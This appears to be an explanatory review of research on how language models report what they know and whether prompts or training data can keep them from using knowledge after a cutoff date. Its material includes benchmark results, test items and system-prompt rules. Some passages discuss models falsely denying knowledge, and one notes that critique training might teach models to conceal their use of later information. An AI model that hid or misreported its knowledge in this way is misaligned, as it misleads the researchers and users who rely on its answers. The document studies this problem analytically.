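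One possible safeguard is to ask the model what it knows and keep only the outcomes it says it does not know. Qian and colleagues built the FinDendro benchmark to test this safeguard and two others, the developer's stated cutoff and an instruction to answer as of a past date. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right answer for 61% of the facts it said it did not know, while guessing would get about 27% right.

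### One fact, four prompts

FinDendro has 2,226 dated facts about the United States from January 1999 to September 2026. They consist of 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices of large companies and 333 monthly outcomes of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate policy. The right answer is always the value published at the time, not a later revision.

Each fact appears in four separate prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, they are:

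| Prompt | Request | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | State the value | Four values |
| Recall | Recall the value from memory | Each value twice, as known or as a best guess |
| Prediction | Predict the value | Each value twice, as already known or as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | The same, assuming that today is 31 May 2023 | Same as for the prediction |

A model could score well on the plain question without remembering anything. The options lie about one typical monthly change apart, so when a figure has hardly moved, the option closest to last month's value is the right one. This trick works for 47% of the economic figures and share prices. Qian and colleagues left those out of the accuracy score, which kept 1,007. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy separately over rises, cuts and no change. A model that always answers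 "unchanged" then scores one third. With four options for the numerical facts and three for the rate decisions, chance is

(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

### Under-claiming

The first column below gives accuracy on the plain question for the 1,340 controlled facts. The second gives the share of all 2,226 facts that the model claimed to know in the recall prompt. The last two give plain-question accuracy separately for the facts it claimed to know and those it did not.

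| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Qian and colleagues conclude from the first two columns that most frontier models know more than they say. But the columns cover different sets of facts, and the first one counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Both problems can be roughly corrected with their own figures. If a model recalls a share *r* of the facts and guesses the rest at chance, then

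accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.27

Solving for *r*, and counting claims on the controlled facts only, gives:

| Model | Recalls (estimate) | Claims to know (controlled facts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 52% |

By this estimate, GPT-5 still claims to know much less than it does, while GPT-4o claims about as much as it knows. DeepSeek's total is also about right, but only because its errors cancel out. It is wrong on a third of the facts it claims to know and right on many it says it does not know. The calculation assumes that a model either recalls a fact or guesses blindly, so it counts partial knowledge as a mixture of the two.

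GPT-5's denials are least reliable where they matter most to a backtest. Up to the third quarter of 2024, where its knowledge of these facts ends, it denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts but got 75% of those right. It denied knowing every later fact and got 33% right. A researcher who kept only the facts GPT-5 denied knowing would still be testing it on many outcomes it had learned.

GPT-5 is good at identifying when its knowledge ends but poor at saying which earlier facts it knows. Most of these errors involve precise numbers. It chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. For the Federal Reserve's decisions, accuracy and claimed knowledge differed by no more than 16 percentage points in any of the four larger models.

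### The price of Intel shares in January 2021

Intel shares closed at $55.51 at the end of January 2021. In the recall prompt, GPT-5 chose the option for not knowing the price and gave 55.51 as a best guess. When instructed to assume that the date was 31 December 2020, it again denied knowing the outcome and predicted 55.51, which would count as a successful forecast in a backtest.

One correct choice among four prices could be luck. Across all the share prices, however, GPT-5 chose correctly 59% of the time, which suggests that it recalled about 45% of the prices and guessed another 14% correctly. By that estimate, about three in four of its correct answers on share prices came from memory. The Intel answer was probably one of them. GPT-5 got it right twice, but this adds little evidence because a model with a fixed habit of guessing would also repeat its answer.

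Declaring a date sharply reduced how often GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome but barely changed its accuracy. Without a date, it claimed to know the outcome in 39% of prediction prompts and answered 76% of the controlled ones correctly. With a date, those figures were 1% and 75%. Llama's rate of claiming to know fell from 63% to zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek's rate rose from 37% to 46%.

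These denials are weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than the ones in the recall prompt. Here, GPT-5 was told to answer as it would have on the earlier date, when nobody knew the outcome, so it was following the instruction when it denied knowing. But it still used prices from after that date. Up to the end of its knowledge, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its dated answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right. After that point, its accuracy was 39%. Someone who saw only the earlier results would mistake GPT-5 for a very good forecaster. Other ways of restricting a model to a past date have to overcome the same problem.

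### Over-claiming

Unlike GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and the two Qwen models err mostly by overstating what they know. Llama claimed to know 53% of the economic figures but got only 32% right, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

Qian and colleagues also measured when each model stops claiming to know facts and when its knowledge ends. They define the claim boundary as the last quarter in which the share of claims stays above half its 2015–2020 level. They date the end of knowledge to when accuracy over two quarters falls below the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. For GPT-5, both dates are the third quarter of 2024. GPT-4o and DeepSeek keep claiming knowledge for one quarter after theirs ends. Llama's accuracy falls to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims continue for seven more quarters, until early 2023.

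Llama's gap stays at six or seven quarters under a looser threshold, while GPT-4o's grows from one quarter to six, so only Llama's gap is robust to the choice of threshold.

Llama's claims of knowledge stop closer to its stated cutoff, December 2023, than to the point where its accuracy falls to chance. These claims may depend on the date in the question rather than on whether the model can recall the particular figure. This is a guess, but it would also explain why GPT-5 disclaims knowledge of everything after its own boundary.

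Training may encourage over-claiming. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 27% chance of being right earns 0.27 points on average, while "I do not know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing for this reason. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) designed a score that rewards restraint. It also measures how well stated confidence matches accuracy, so it isn't purely a rate of over-claiming. Their 3,000 questions cover invented things, events after a model's cutoff, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. Scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models could find an answer when a document contained it.

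In FinDendro, a model can say it does not know a fact and still give its best guess, so it has much less incentive to bluff. This may be one reason GPT-5 so often says it does not know. It might claim knowledge more often in a test where admitting ignorance meant losing the point.

### Why a false "I do not know" need not be a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to accept as true. GPT-5's denial about Intel was probably false, but FinDendro records only which option the model picked, so it contains no evidence that GPT-5 represented the price as something it knew. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no working definition when researchers cannot tell what a model considers true.

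Whatever part of the model produces the claim may also be unable to distinguish a weak memory from an informed guess. Suppose that the Intel price appeared in a few articles in GPT-5's training text and, as a result, GPT-5 gives 55.51 a probability of 45%. Another company's share price for that month never appeared, but the text showed that the shares had been rising, so GPT-5 gives the second-highest option 45% as well. These numbers are invented. If the claim to know depends only on the probability of the best option, the model must treat both cases alike, and "I do not know" is a sensible answer in each.

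Whether GPT-5 claims to know a fact then depends on how confident it must be to say so. It is right on 95% of the facts it claims to know, so its threshold seems high. A person who was three-quarters sure of a share price to the cent probably wouldn't claim to know it either. If so, GPT-5's denials are cautious rather than deceptive, but they are still useless for identifying outcomes it never learned.

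*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) gives some support to the idea of a threshold. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the replies with the models' results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the first was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for overall ability. The models seemed to judge what language models in general can answer, with little insight into their own memory.

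FinDendro's share prices fit that description. GPT-5, DeepSeek and GPT-4o claimed to know 5%, 2% and 0% of them, in line with the view that no model remembers share prices, but got 59%, 49% and 33% right. Other FinDendro results suggest that a model's claim to know a particular fact is somewhat useful for predicting whether it will get that fact right. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, GPT-5 was 18 points more accurate on those it claimed to know, and GPT-4o was 39 points more accurate. But this comparison mixed rate decisions with share prices, so some of the difference may arise only because some kinds of question are easier.

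Experiments on the internals of models also suggest that knowing a fact and judging that one knows it are partly separate. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the subject of a question inside Qwen2.5 models, then restored the original internal values one layer at a time. The model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it could answer recovered most when they restored layers about two thirds of the way through the model. Earlier work on other models located the facts about one third of the way through.

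Fu and colleagues then finetuned seven models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six the judgement became worse at separating questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model would get right receives a higher score than one it would get wrong. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The three-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while its AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.52. Some models came to underestimate what they knew and others to overestimate it. Training the judgement afterwards repaired it, so the information was available but the model had not learned to use it. The same could happen whenever a developer adds knowledge late in training, though nobody has shown that it happened to GPT-5.

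Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default and that internal features that respond to familiar names suppress this default, according to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This could explain some over-claiming, since a familiar name does not guarantee that the model knows the fact in question. It doesn't explain the denials about Intel, a name that must have appeared many thousands of times in GPT-5's training text.

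### How to tell a memory from a guess

The simplest test is to ask for the price without offering any options. A model can pick 55.51 from a list one time in four by guessing, but it has almost no chance of producing the price to the cent unless it has stored the number. FinDendro never uses this test, so it may be measuring whether GPT-5 can recognize the price, while the recall prompt is about whether it can recall it. GPT-5's denial would then be accurate in the sense that it could not have produced the price unaided.

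A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when asked. Google Research tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95–98% of the facts when given the original passage up to that point, but without reasoning they failed to answer ordinary questions about 25–33% of them. Nearly all the models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original sentence, unless they could choose the answer from a list.

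A model that fails to produce the price might still have stored it. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but never generated it in 1,000 attempts. In the tests by Google Research, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly. GPT-5 also reasoned before answering in FinDendro, so it may have recovered some prices that it could not recall directly.

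*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that falls between recognition and free recall. The researchers give the model only the first token of the answer as a cue and let it write the rest. They also try wrong cues that fit the question and were equally probable beforehand. If the model completes the right answer after the right cue but writes nothing equally convincing after the wrong ones, it has probably stored the answer. For the Intel price, the right cue might be "55" and the wrong ones "52" and "58".

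None of these tests shows whether the model could have reported its knowledge correctly. To test this, researchers could ask GPT-5 how likely it is to know each fact, instead of whether it knows it. If it gave about 75% for the facts it says it does not know, it would be judging its own knowledge well but setting a strict threshold for claiming to know something. If it gave 27%, it would be unaware of what it knows. Evidence of lying would require more, such as an internal sign that the model represents the fact as known, together with denials that become more frequent when they benefit it.

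Another test is to tell the model that it has a different cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which states a cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. After the researchers wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November at a summit in San Francisco.

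The example suggests that a model can deny knowing something because of the date it takes as its cutoff, not because it searched its memory and found nothing. It is less convincing as proof of hidden knowledge. Newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that the model could have guessed the most likely date. The model's answer first calls the meeting "planned" and then says it took place. The model could have learned of the plan from forecasts written before the cutoff, and the new cutoff may have led it to report the plan as fact. Repeating the test on unscheduled events from November 2023 would show whether the model knew about the meeting or guessed.

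The same paper warns that a backtest can reveal outcomes even if the model has not memorized them. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if it is no. Search tools also leak later information. A search limited to January–September 2024 returned a page supposedly from 14 January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October.

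### Chance may be the wrong comparison

The argument that GPT-5 knows answers it denies knowing depends on it scoring higher than a model that does not know them, and such a model would not necessarily score at chance. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models whether US economic growth had been above 2% in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024, with no other information. They compared ordinary models with point-in-time models, which developers train only on text from before a fixed date.

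Models that could not have known most of the outcomes reached an AUC of up to 0.64. The highest score came from a model with data up to 2011, which still scored 0.60 on later years. Such a model can do better than chance if tendencies in its answers happen to match periods of strong or weak growth. Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of them clearly beat a point-in-time model that had only earlier data for each quarter, so they appear to remember outcomes.

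By this standard, a fairer comparison for GPT-5 is its 33% score on facts from after its knowledge ends. It scored far higher, 75%, on earlier facts that it disclaimed. The two scores are much closer for GPT-4o (37% and 32%) and Llama (31% and 27%), so their denials hide little knowledge. However, the later facts may be easier or harder to guess than the earlier ones. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend comparing models on the same questions.

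They also show why forecasting results alone are a poor way to detect memory. They used the models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to estimate current economic growth. With models that might have known the outcome, the error ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than with the point-in-time model, but their test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more. Asking a model directly about a past outcome is a much more sensitive test.

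Point-in-time models would be the natural comparison for FinDendro as well, but the ones available are too weak. Qian and colleagues tested three families with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Many of these models picked the first option whatever the question, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer. Accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after each training cutoff, with no difference distinguishable from zero. Because the models did no better on facts from the years their training covered, the test could not have detected a boundary and does not show that such models are free of hindsight. Arunkumar and colleagues likewise could not tell whether their small models remembered anything.

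FinDendro's main finding of under-claiming rests largely on one model, GPT-5, which answered each prompt once. All the facts are monthly figures from one economy, and most are numbers that people seldom memorise. The controls rule out success by repeating last month's value, but a model could still extrapolate a trend or work out a price from related facts. GPT-5 might also make different claims in free-form answers than it does when choosing from eight options. A researcher running a backtest on GPT-5 would still do well to start after the last quarter in which it demonstrably knows facts of the relevant kind, and to leave a margin, because neither its denials nor a declared date will remove what it learned before then.

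## Keeping a model in the past by instruction or by training data

When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date, it stopped claiming to know later share prices but kept picking the right ones. Researchers who need answers free of later knowledge, for a backtest or a historical study, can either instruct a model to leave out everything after a date, perhaps with extra training to help it comply, or use a point-in-time model, which is trained without the later text. An instruction leaves the knowledge in the model, which holds back some facts much more easily than others. Strictly limiting the training data gives cleaner evidence, but the resulting models are weaker, and the method works only if the documents are dated correctly.

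### Three kinds of forgetting

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tests whether an instruction can keep a model in the past, using three sets of questions. The prompt tells the model that its memory ends on the last day of a given year, forbids it to use any later information, even if it seems obvious, and asks for an answer without explanation. The success rates below are averages over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, each tested with two wordings of the instruction.

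| Test set | Items | Example (cutoff) | With full knowledge | Under the cutoff | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 675 | Who is the US president? (2022) | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Semantic | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | A video platform | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| Counterfactual | 689 | In which year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2021 | 2020 | 19.2% |

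In the factual and counterfactual sets, the model chooses between two answers and succeeds if the instruction makes it switch. The semantic score is less strict. Software compares the model's definition with the old and new meanings and counts any shift towards the old one as a success, so a definition that still mentions the video platform could pass. The answer key also has at least one mistake, since it gives "yes" as the present-day answer to whether Greenland is in the European Economic Community, which Greenland left in 1985.

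### Why consequences are hardest to forget

To name the president in 2022, a model only has to recall who held office that year. Giving the year of the Olympics as expected in 2018 is harder because the question never mentions the pandemic. The model has to recall that the Games took place in 2021, trace the delay to the pandemic, recognize that the pandemic came after 2018, and work out when the Games would have been held without it. It can't reject "2021" just for being after the cutoff, since any answer to this question would be.

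A model that must answer immediately has little room for these steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base model as V3, succeeded on 72% and 70% of the counterfactual questions under the two wordings, compared with 15% and 13% for V3. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 48% and 53%. The low average in the table describes models that answer directly, and an instruction can work better when the model reasons first. But a model that decides to "ignore the pandemic" has used its later knowledge to choose what to ignore. Although its answer is right, someone running a backtest would want a model that doesn't know which event mattered.

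The Olympics question also tests how a model handles forecasts. For years, pages gave 2020 as the date of the Games, and later reports gave 2021, so a model following the instruction has to prefer the old schedule to the reports. Some items make this too easy. For example, a model could answer the question about which year UEFA Euro 2020 is due by taking the year from the name.

### Stating the cutoff before answering

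Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept one of these instructions and added a short step before the answer. In Self-Recall, the model first writes a sentence stating its own cutoff. In Question-Recall, it writes a sentence of relevant facts with their years. The table gives the share of counterfactual questions on which each model chose the answer that was right under the cutoff:

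| Added to the instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

These baselines are not comparable with the earlier 19.2%, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all three models answered correctly without a cutoff.

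Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning leads the model to recall and use later facts. DeepSeek-R1 and o3, which did well, learned to reason in training, whereas GPT-4o was only prompted to reason. GPT-OSS-120B also learned to reason in training, and its score hardly changed. The difference in training is a plausible explanation for the two studies' seemingly conflicting results, but they tested few models.

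A second test used 900 wars, battles and other events since 1201 that Llama could date correctly. Llama had to say whether an event of that name had ever occurred, with the cutoff set in the year of the event or up to nine years before it. Llama correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both recall steps. Thinking step by step also helped here, raising the rate to 82.2%. However, "no" is the right answer at every cutoff, so a prompt that merely made Llama say "no" more often would also score higher. The test needs some cutoffs after the event to check for this.

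### Scheduled or completed

The results of prompting alone also depend on wording. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models revealed less later information when told to use only information available before a date than when told to assume that today is that date. Putting the restriction before the question worked better than putting it after.

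One remedy is to train the model to judge answers against a cutoff. "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is true, but it is acceptable only if the cutoff falls after the purchase in 2022. Ordinary finetuning uses only good answers, so its training data contain no unacceptable answers or explanations of what is wrong with them.

For encyclopaedia-style answers, the judging follows a rule that separates forecasts from reports. A model may say that a later event was scheduled, planned, announced or expected, provided that people knew this before the cutoff. It may not say that the event happened, opened or ended. The paper's worked example asks for five facts about the 2020 Summer Olympics as of 1 January 2020:

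| The model's claim | Judgement |
|---|---|
| The Games were scheduled for Tokyo | Acceptable |
| The opening ceremony was planned for 24 July 2020 | Acceptable |
| The programme was set to include 33 sports and 339 events | Acceptable |
| The Olympic Village was in Musashino Forest Park | Factually wrong, as it was in the Harumi area |
| The torch relay began on 26 March 2020 | Not acceptable, as the relay was only scheduled |

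One bad claim is enough to fail the whole answer. The critique mentions only the wrong tense in the last claim, but the error is more serious because the relay did not begin that day. The organisers postponed it along with the Games, and it started in March 2021. The model probably restated the schedule as a report of what happened.

The study counts a claim as a leak if later information supports it and earlier information does not. Nothing supports the claim that the relay began in March 2020, so this error would lower the accuracy score rather than count as a leak. If the relay had started on time, the same sentence would have counted as a leak, even if the model had learned the date only from forecasts.

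### Training on critiques

GPT-5.4 acted as the teacher. It received a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, and wrote a short critique that ended in a verdict of right or wrong. For questions about the date of an event it also received the true date. For the encyclopaedia-style answers it had to rely on its own knowledge, which may be why it missed the postponed relay. Ding and colleagues then finetuned two assistants, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, to produce these critiques, minimising

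loss = −log P(critique, verdict | question, cutoff, candidate answer)

Each date question appeared in 12 versions, which combined three cutoffs (1, 14 and 30 days before the event), two wordings of the restriction and two positions for it. Encyclopaedia-style prompts kept one cutoff and appeared in four versions. This gave 9,072 date-question examples and 5,268 encyclopaedia-style examples, of which 80% went into training. During testing, the models answered directly without writing a critique, so the training could help only if learning to judge answers also improved the answers they gave.

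| Model and method | Date questions leaked | Encyclopaedia claims leaked | Encyclopaedia claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, cutoff in the prompt | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
| with worked examples | 21.8% | 26.8% | 60.0% |
| with a self-check | 29.5% | 22.0% | 62.8% |
| finetuned on good answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
| finetuned on critiques | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4, cutoff in the prompt | 22.3% | 13.3% | 81.4% |
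| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cutoff in the prompt | 42.0% | 15.8% | 79.8% |

The larger Qwen model improved similarly, from 69.8% to 5.8% on date questions and from 23.3% to 11.8% on encyclopaedia claims. Models trained with one wording or position of the restriction did nearly as well when tested with the other.

The near-perfect score on date questions is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would also score perfectly. Every cutoff in this test precedes the event, and that answer never counts as a leak. The study doesn't test whether the trained model still gives the dates of events from before the cutoff.

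The encyclopaedia test is better evidence because the model has to produce facts. Leakage fell by about a third while accuracy rose. When the critiques checked only whether claims were true and ignored the cutoff, leakage stayed at 22.0% and accuracy at 61.8%, so the improvements evidently came from the judgements about time.

Some of the answers counted as leaks may be forecasts. GPT-5.4 gave the correct date for 49.6% of events when the cutoff was the day before the event, but for only 7.2% when it was 30 days before. One question is about when rescuers brought a football team out of a flooded cave in Thailand, which they finished on 10 July 2018. Eight of the twelve boys were out by 9 July, so 10 July was a sensible prediction.

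Other leaks are subtler and still follow the rule about tense. Asked for facts about the actress Emma Watson as of January 2011, the untrained model with worked examples wrote that she "had not yet become" a UN goodwill ambassador. That is correct, but a person writing in 2011 would have had little reason to say it.

According to the checklist at the end of the paper, such training could teach models to conceal their use of later knowledge. For a backtest, this is the main objection to the approach. A model that has learned not to mention the sale of Twitter might still use it to predict the company's value, and a critic would find no sign of this in the answer.

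### Building a model one year at a time

A point-in-time model has no knowledge of later events to suppress if its training data contain no text from after its cutoff. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) started with a corpus of 7 billion tokens published before 2000. They trained the first ChronoGPT on it for about three passes, then continued training on the text of each following year and saved a copy for each December cutoff. The result is 26 models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. A sister series, ChronoBERT, fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

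Turning a model trained only on older text into an assistant can introduce later knowledge, because the example conversations are modern. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to check each conversation for anything that was unavailable or unimportant before 2000. The researchers kept about 425,000 exchanges that GPT-4.1 cleared with full confidence, and used the same set for every cutoff.

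In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) used a different test to filter conversations for a newer series of models. They had GPT-5 nano remove statements that could become outdated. The filter's instructions list "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example to keep, since it will stay true. But React 18, a programming tool, came out in 2022, so the statement is too recent for their earliest model, which has a cutoff of 2013.

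### How wrong dates let later text in

Later text gets into pretraining data mainly through dating errors. He et al. warn that scanned print can carry the wrong date, which would put later text into an earlier model. Kocur measured the problem in his Polish corpus, which is supposed to end in 1918. Before cleaning, 331 documents contained the name Hitler. Kocur removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text, although a few hundred of these were only duplicates. Some later text still got through because one library classified translations by the literary period of the original. Volumes of Proust translated into Polish in the late 1930s entered the corpus this way.

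A filter can also wrongly remove genuine period texts, since these sometimes mention later years. Kocur therefore excluded documents that mentioned late years only if their spelling also looked modern. Deleting every page that mentions a future year would remove much of the forecast text, and a model trained on the rest would learn little about what people at the time expected.

Kelly and colleagues sorted FineWeb, a dataset of web text, by what they call publication dates, but those dates record when Common Crawl fetched each page. Fetch dates are safe for enforcing a cutoff, since a page fetched in 2014 cannot contain text from 2015. They do not help separate forecasts from reports, because that requires knowing when the text was written.

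### Answers about later presidents

To check for leaks of later information, He and colleagues gave each instruction-tuned ChronoGPT a list of three successive US presidents with the years they took office, then the year of the next inauguration, and had it fill in the name. Each model wrote only two tokens, so an answer of "George W." means George W. Bush.

| Data end in | Took office 2001 | 2009 | 2017 | 2021 |
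|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Bill Clinton | Bill Clinton | Clinton | Obama |
| 2005 | George W. | George W. | George W. | George W. |
| 2010 | George W. | Barack Obama | Barack Obama | Bill Gates |
| 2020 | George W. | George W. | Donald Trump | Bill Clinton |
| 2021 | George W. | George W. | Donald Trump | Joe Biden |

The prompt for 2021 lists Obama among the earlier presidents, so the 1999 model's answer of "Obama" is not a leak of later data. Across all 26 models, 67 of the 83 answers about years within the training period were right, and none of the 73 answers about later years were. A similar test on major events had the same outcome. For the virus behind the health crisis of 2003, the model with data to 2000 gave Ebola as its answer, and SARS quickly replaced such guesses in the next three years' models.

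These results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence against a leak. Every version from 2015 onwards names Bush for 2009, although its data cover all of Obama's first term. A model that can't recall a fact from thousands of pages is unlikely to reproduce one from a few misdated scans. The point-in-time models that Qian and colleagues tested on financial facts had the same weakness. A correct answer about a later event would not prove a leak either. The 2020 version of ChronoBERT named Trump as the winner in 2024, apparently because it tended to name recent presidents.

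No model in either series with data ending in the election years 2000, 2008, 2016, 2020 or 2024 named the incoming president, although by the end of those years newspapers had reported the result and were previewing the inauguration. Four of these cases have a later ChronoGPT model for comparison. In three of them, the next year's model got the name right, and for Obama it took two years. A few weeks of reports may be too little to outweigh years of text about the previous president, though models this small might also have failed for other reasons.

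### What a clean cutoff costs

The ChronoGPT assistants are weak. In comparisons judged by another model, they beat Qwen1.5 1.8B only 13% to 17% of the time. Qwen1.5 1.8B is an assistant of similar size, but it was trained on about 31 times as much text.

Kelly and colleagues narrowed the gap by training a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with yearly versions from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Its average was about the same as that of the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, at 58.5%. It came close to Gemma 3 4B on everyday physical reasoning but trailed it by 16 points on yes-or-no questions about a passage. These results are less favourable than their conclusion that a model gives up "very little" by avoiding later text. They report no test of whether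 their yearly models know about later events.

This difference in ability makes it hard to say how much hindsight contributes to a result. He and colleagues had models classify headlines as good or bad for a company's shares, simulated trading on the answers and computed

Sharpe ratio = average return / standard deviation of returns

ChronoGPT scored 0.95 when the version from the previous year was always used. Llama 3.2 3B, which was trained on text from the whole period, scored 1.76. The researchers infer that at least 54% of Llama's apparent success survives without hindsight. The rest could come from hindsight or from better reading. A one-billion-parameter Llama, also trained without a date restriction, scored only 0.38, so training on later text did not guarantee a high score.

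For writing in a historical voice or explaining what people believed in 2015, a strong model prompted with a carefully worded cutoff date is probably the better choice, because a reader can check the answer for anachronisms. Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, in which verb tenses were hard to shift, suggest that the prompt will not change everything. A prompt is not enough for testing whether a model could have predicted an event, because readers cannot tell from the answer whether knowledge of the outcome influenced it. A point-in-time model, trained only on text from before the event, gives a meaningful result for this test even if it is a poor model. A low score from it is easier to interpret than a high score from a model whose training data may include the outcome.

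### An experiment on forecast text

Dated corpora would also let researchers test directly how forecasts affect a model, using real events alongside the invented elections proposed earlier. A first test would need no new training, because Kelly and colleagues have released their yearly models. The data for the December 2019 model contain years of plans for the Tokyo Olympics but no reports of the Games taking place. Researchers could ask this model about the Games without giving a date and compare the probabilities of "took place" and "will take place". Repeating the test on the 2020 and 2021 models would show how the answers change once the data include pages about the postponement, and then about the Games themselves.

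To find the cause, researchers would have to repeat one year of training, starting from the previous December's model. One run would use all of that year's text, another would leave out forecasts about a set of events, and a third would leave out the same number of unrelated pages. The events should be ones that organisers first announced that year and scheduled for the next, because the starting model would already have been trained on any earlier forecasts. Some of the events should later have been cancelled or postponed. If both runs that kept the forecasts described such an event as having happened, and the run without them did not, the forecasts would be the source of the error.

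Training all 12 yearly versions took about 28,000 GPU-hours, so repeating each year might take around 2,300. Establishing when people wrote the pages about these events would be harder.

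## What models are told to say about the date and their cutoff

A model told to answer as of 2018 has to ignore things it has learned. More often, an assistant lacks newer information because people use it months or years after its training data end. Developers therefore supply today's date, a cutoff and rules for the time in between. With these, the model can state the date and the cutoff correctly, but it gets no better at telling which facts it knows.

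### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its Claude apps. The 9 November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, 2026) includes the current date and time and puts the model's reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026. Anthropic tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone in the present. If a user makes a claim about events after that month and the model can't search, it should neither confirm nor deny the claim. If asked who holds an office, it should give the latest name it has, warn that the name may be out of date and suggest a web search. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant.

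A chatbot that followed the rule against denials would not have told people in January that Nicolás Maduro was still in power. The rule is older than this prompt. Anthropic's *System Prompts* has a longer version for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, and for Claude Opus 4.7, from April.

The comparison with a well-informed person is more useful than a date alone. Someone brought forward from May to November 2026 would assume that the football World Cup planned for that summer had taken place, but would not know who won. However, the paragraph on the cutoff doesn't include an instruction to check whether remembered information comes from a report or only a forecast, so a model could follow the whole paragraph and still present a planned opening date as the latest news.

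Another passage does give the source of a piece of the model's knowledge. Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, after Opus 5's training data ends. The prompt describes these events and adds that Claude knows about them "only from this notice", so the model can confirm the suspension without claiming to remember it.

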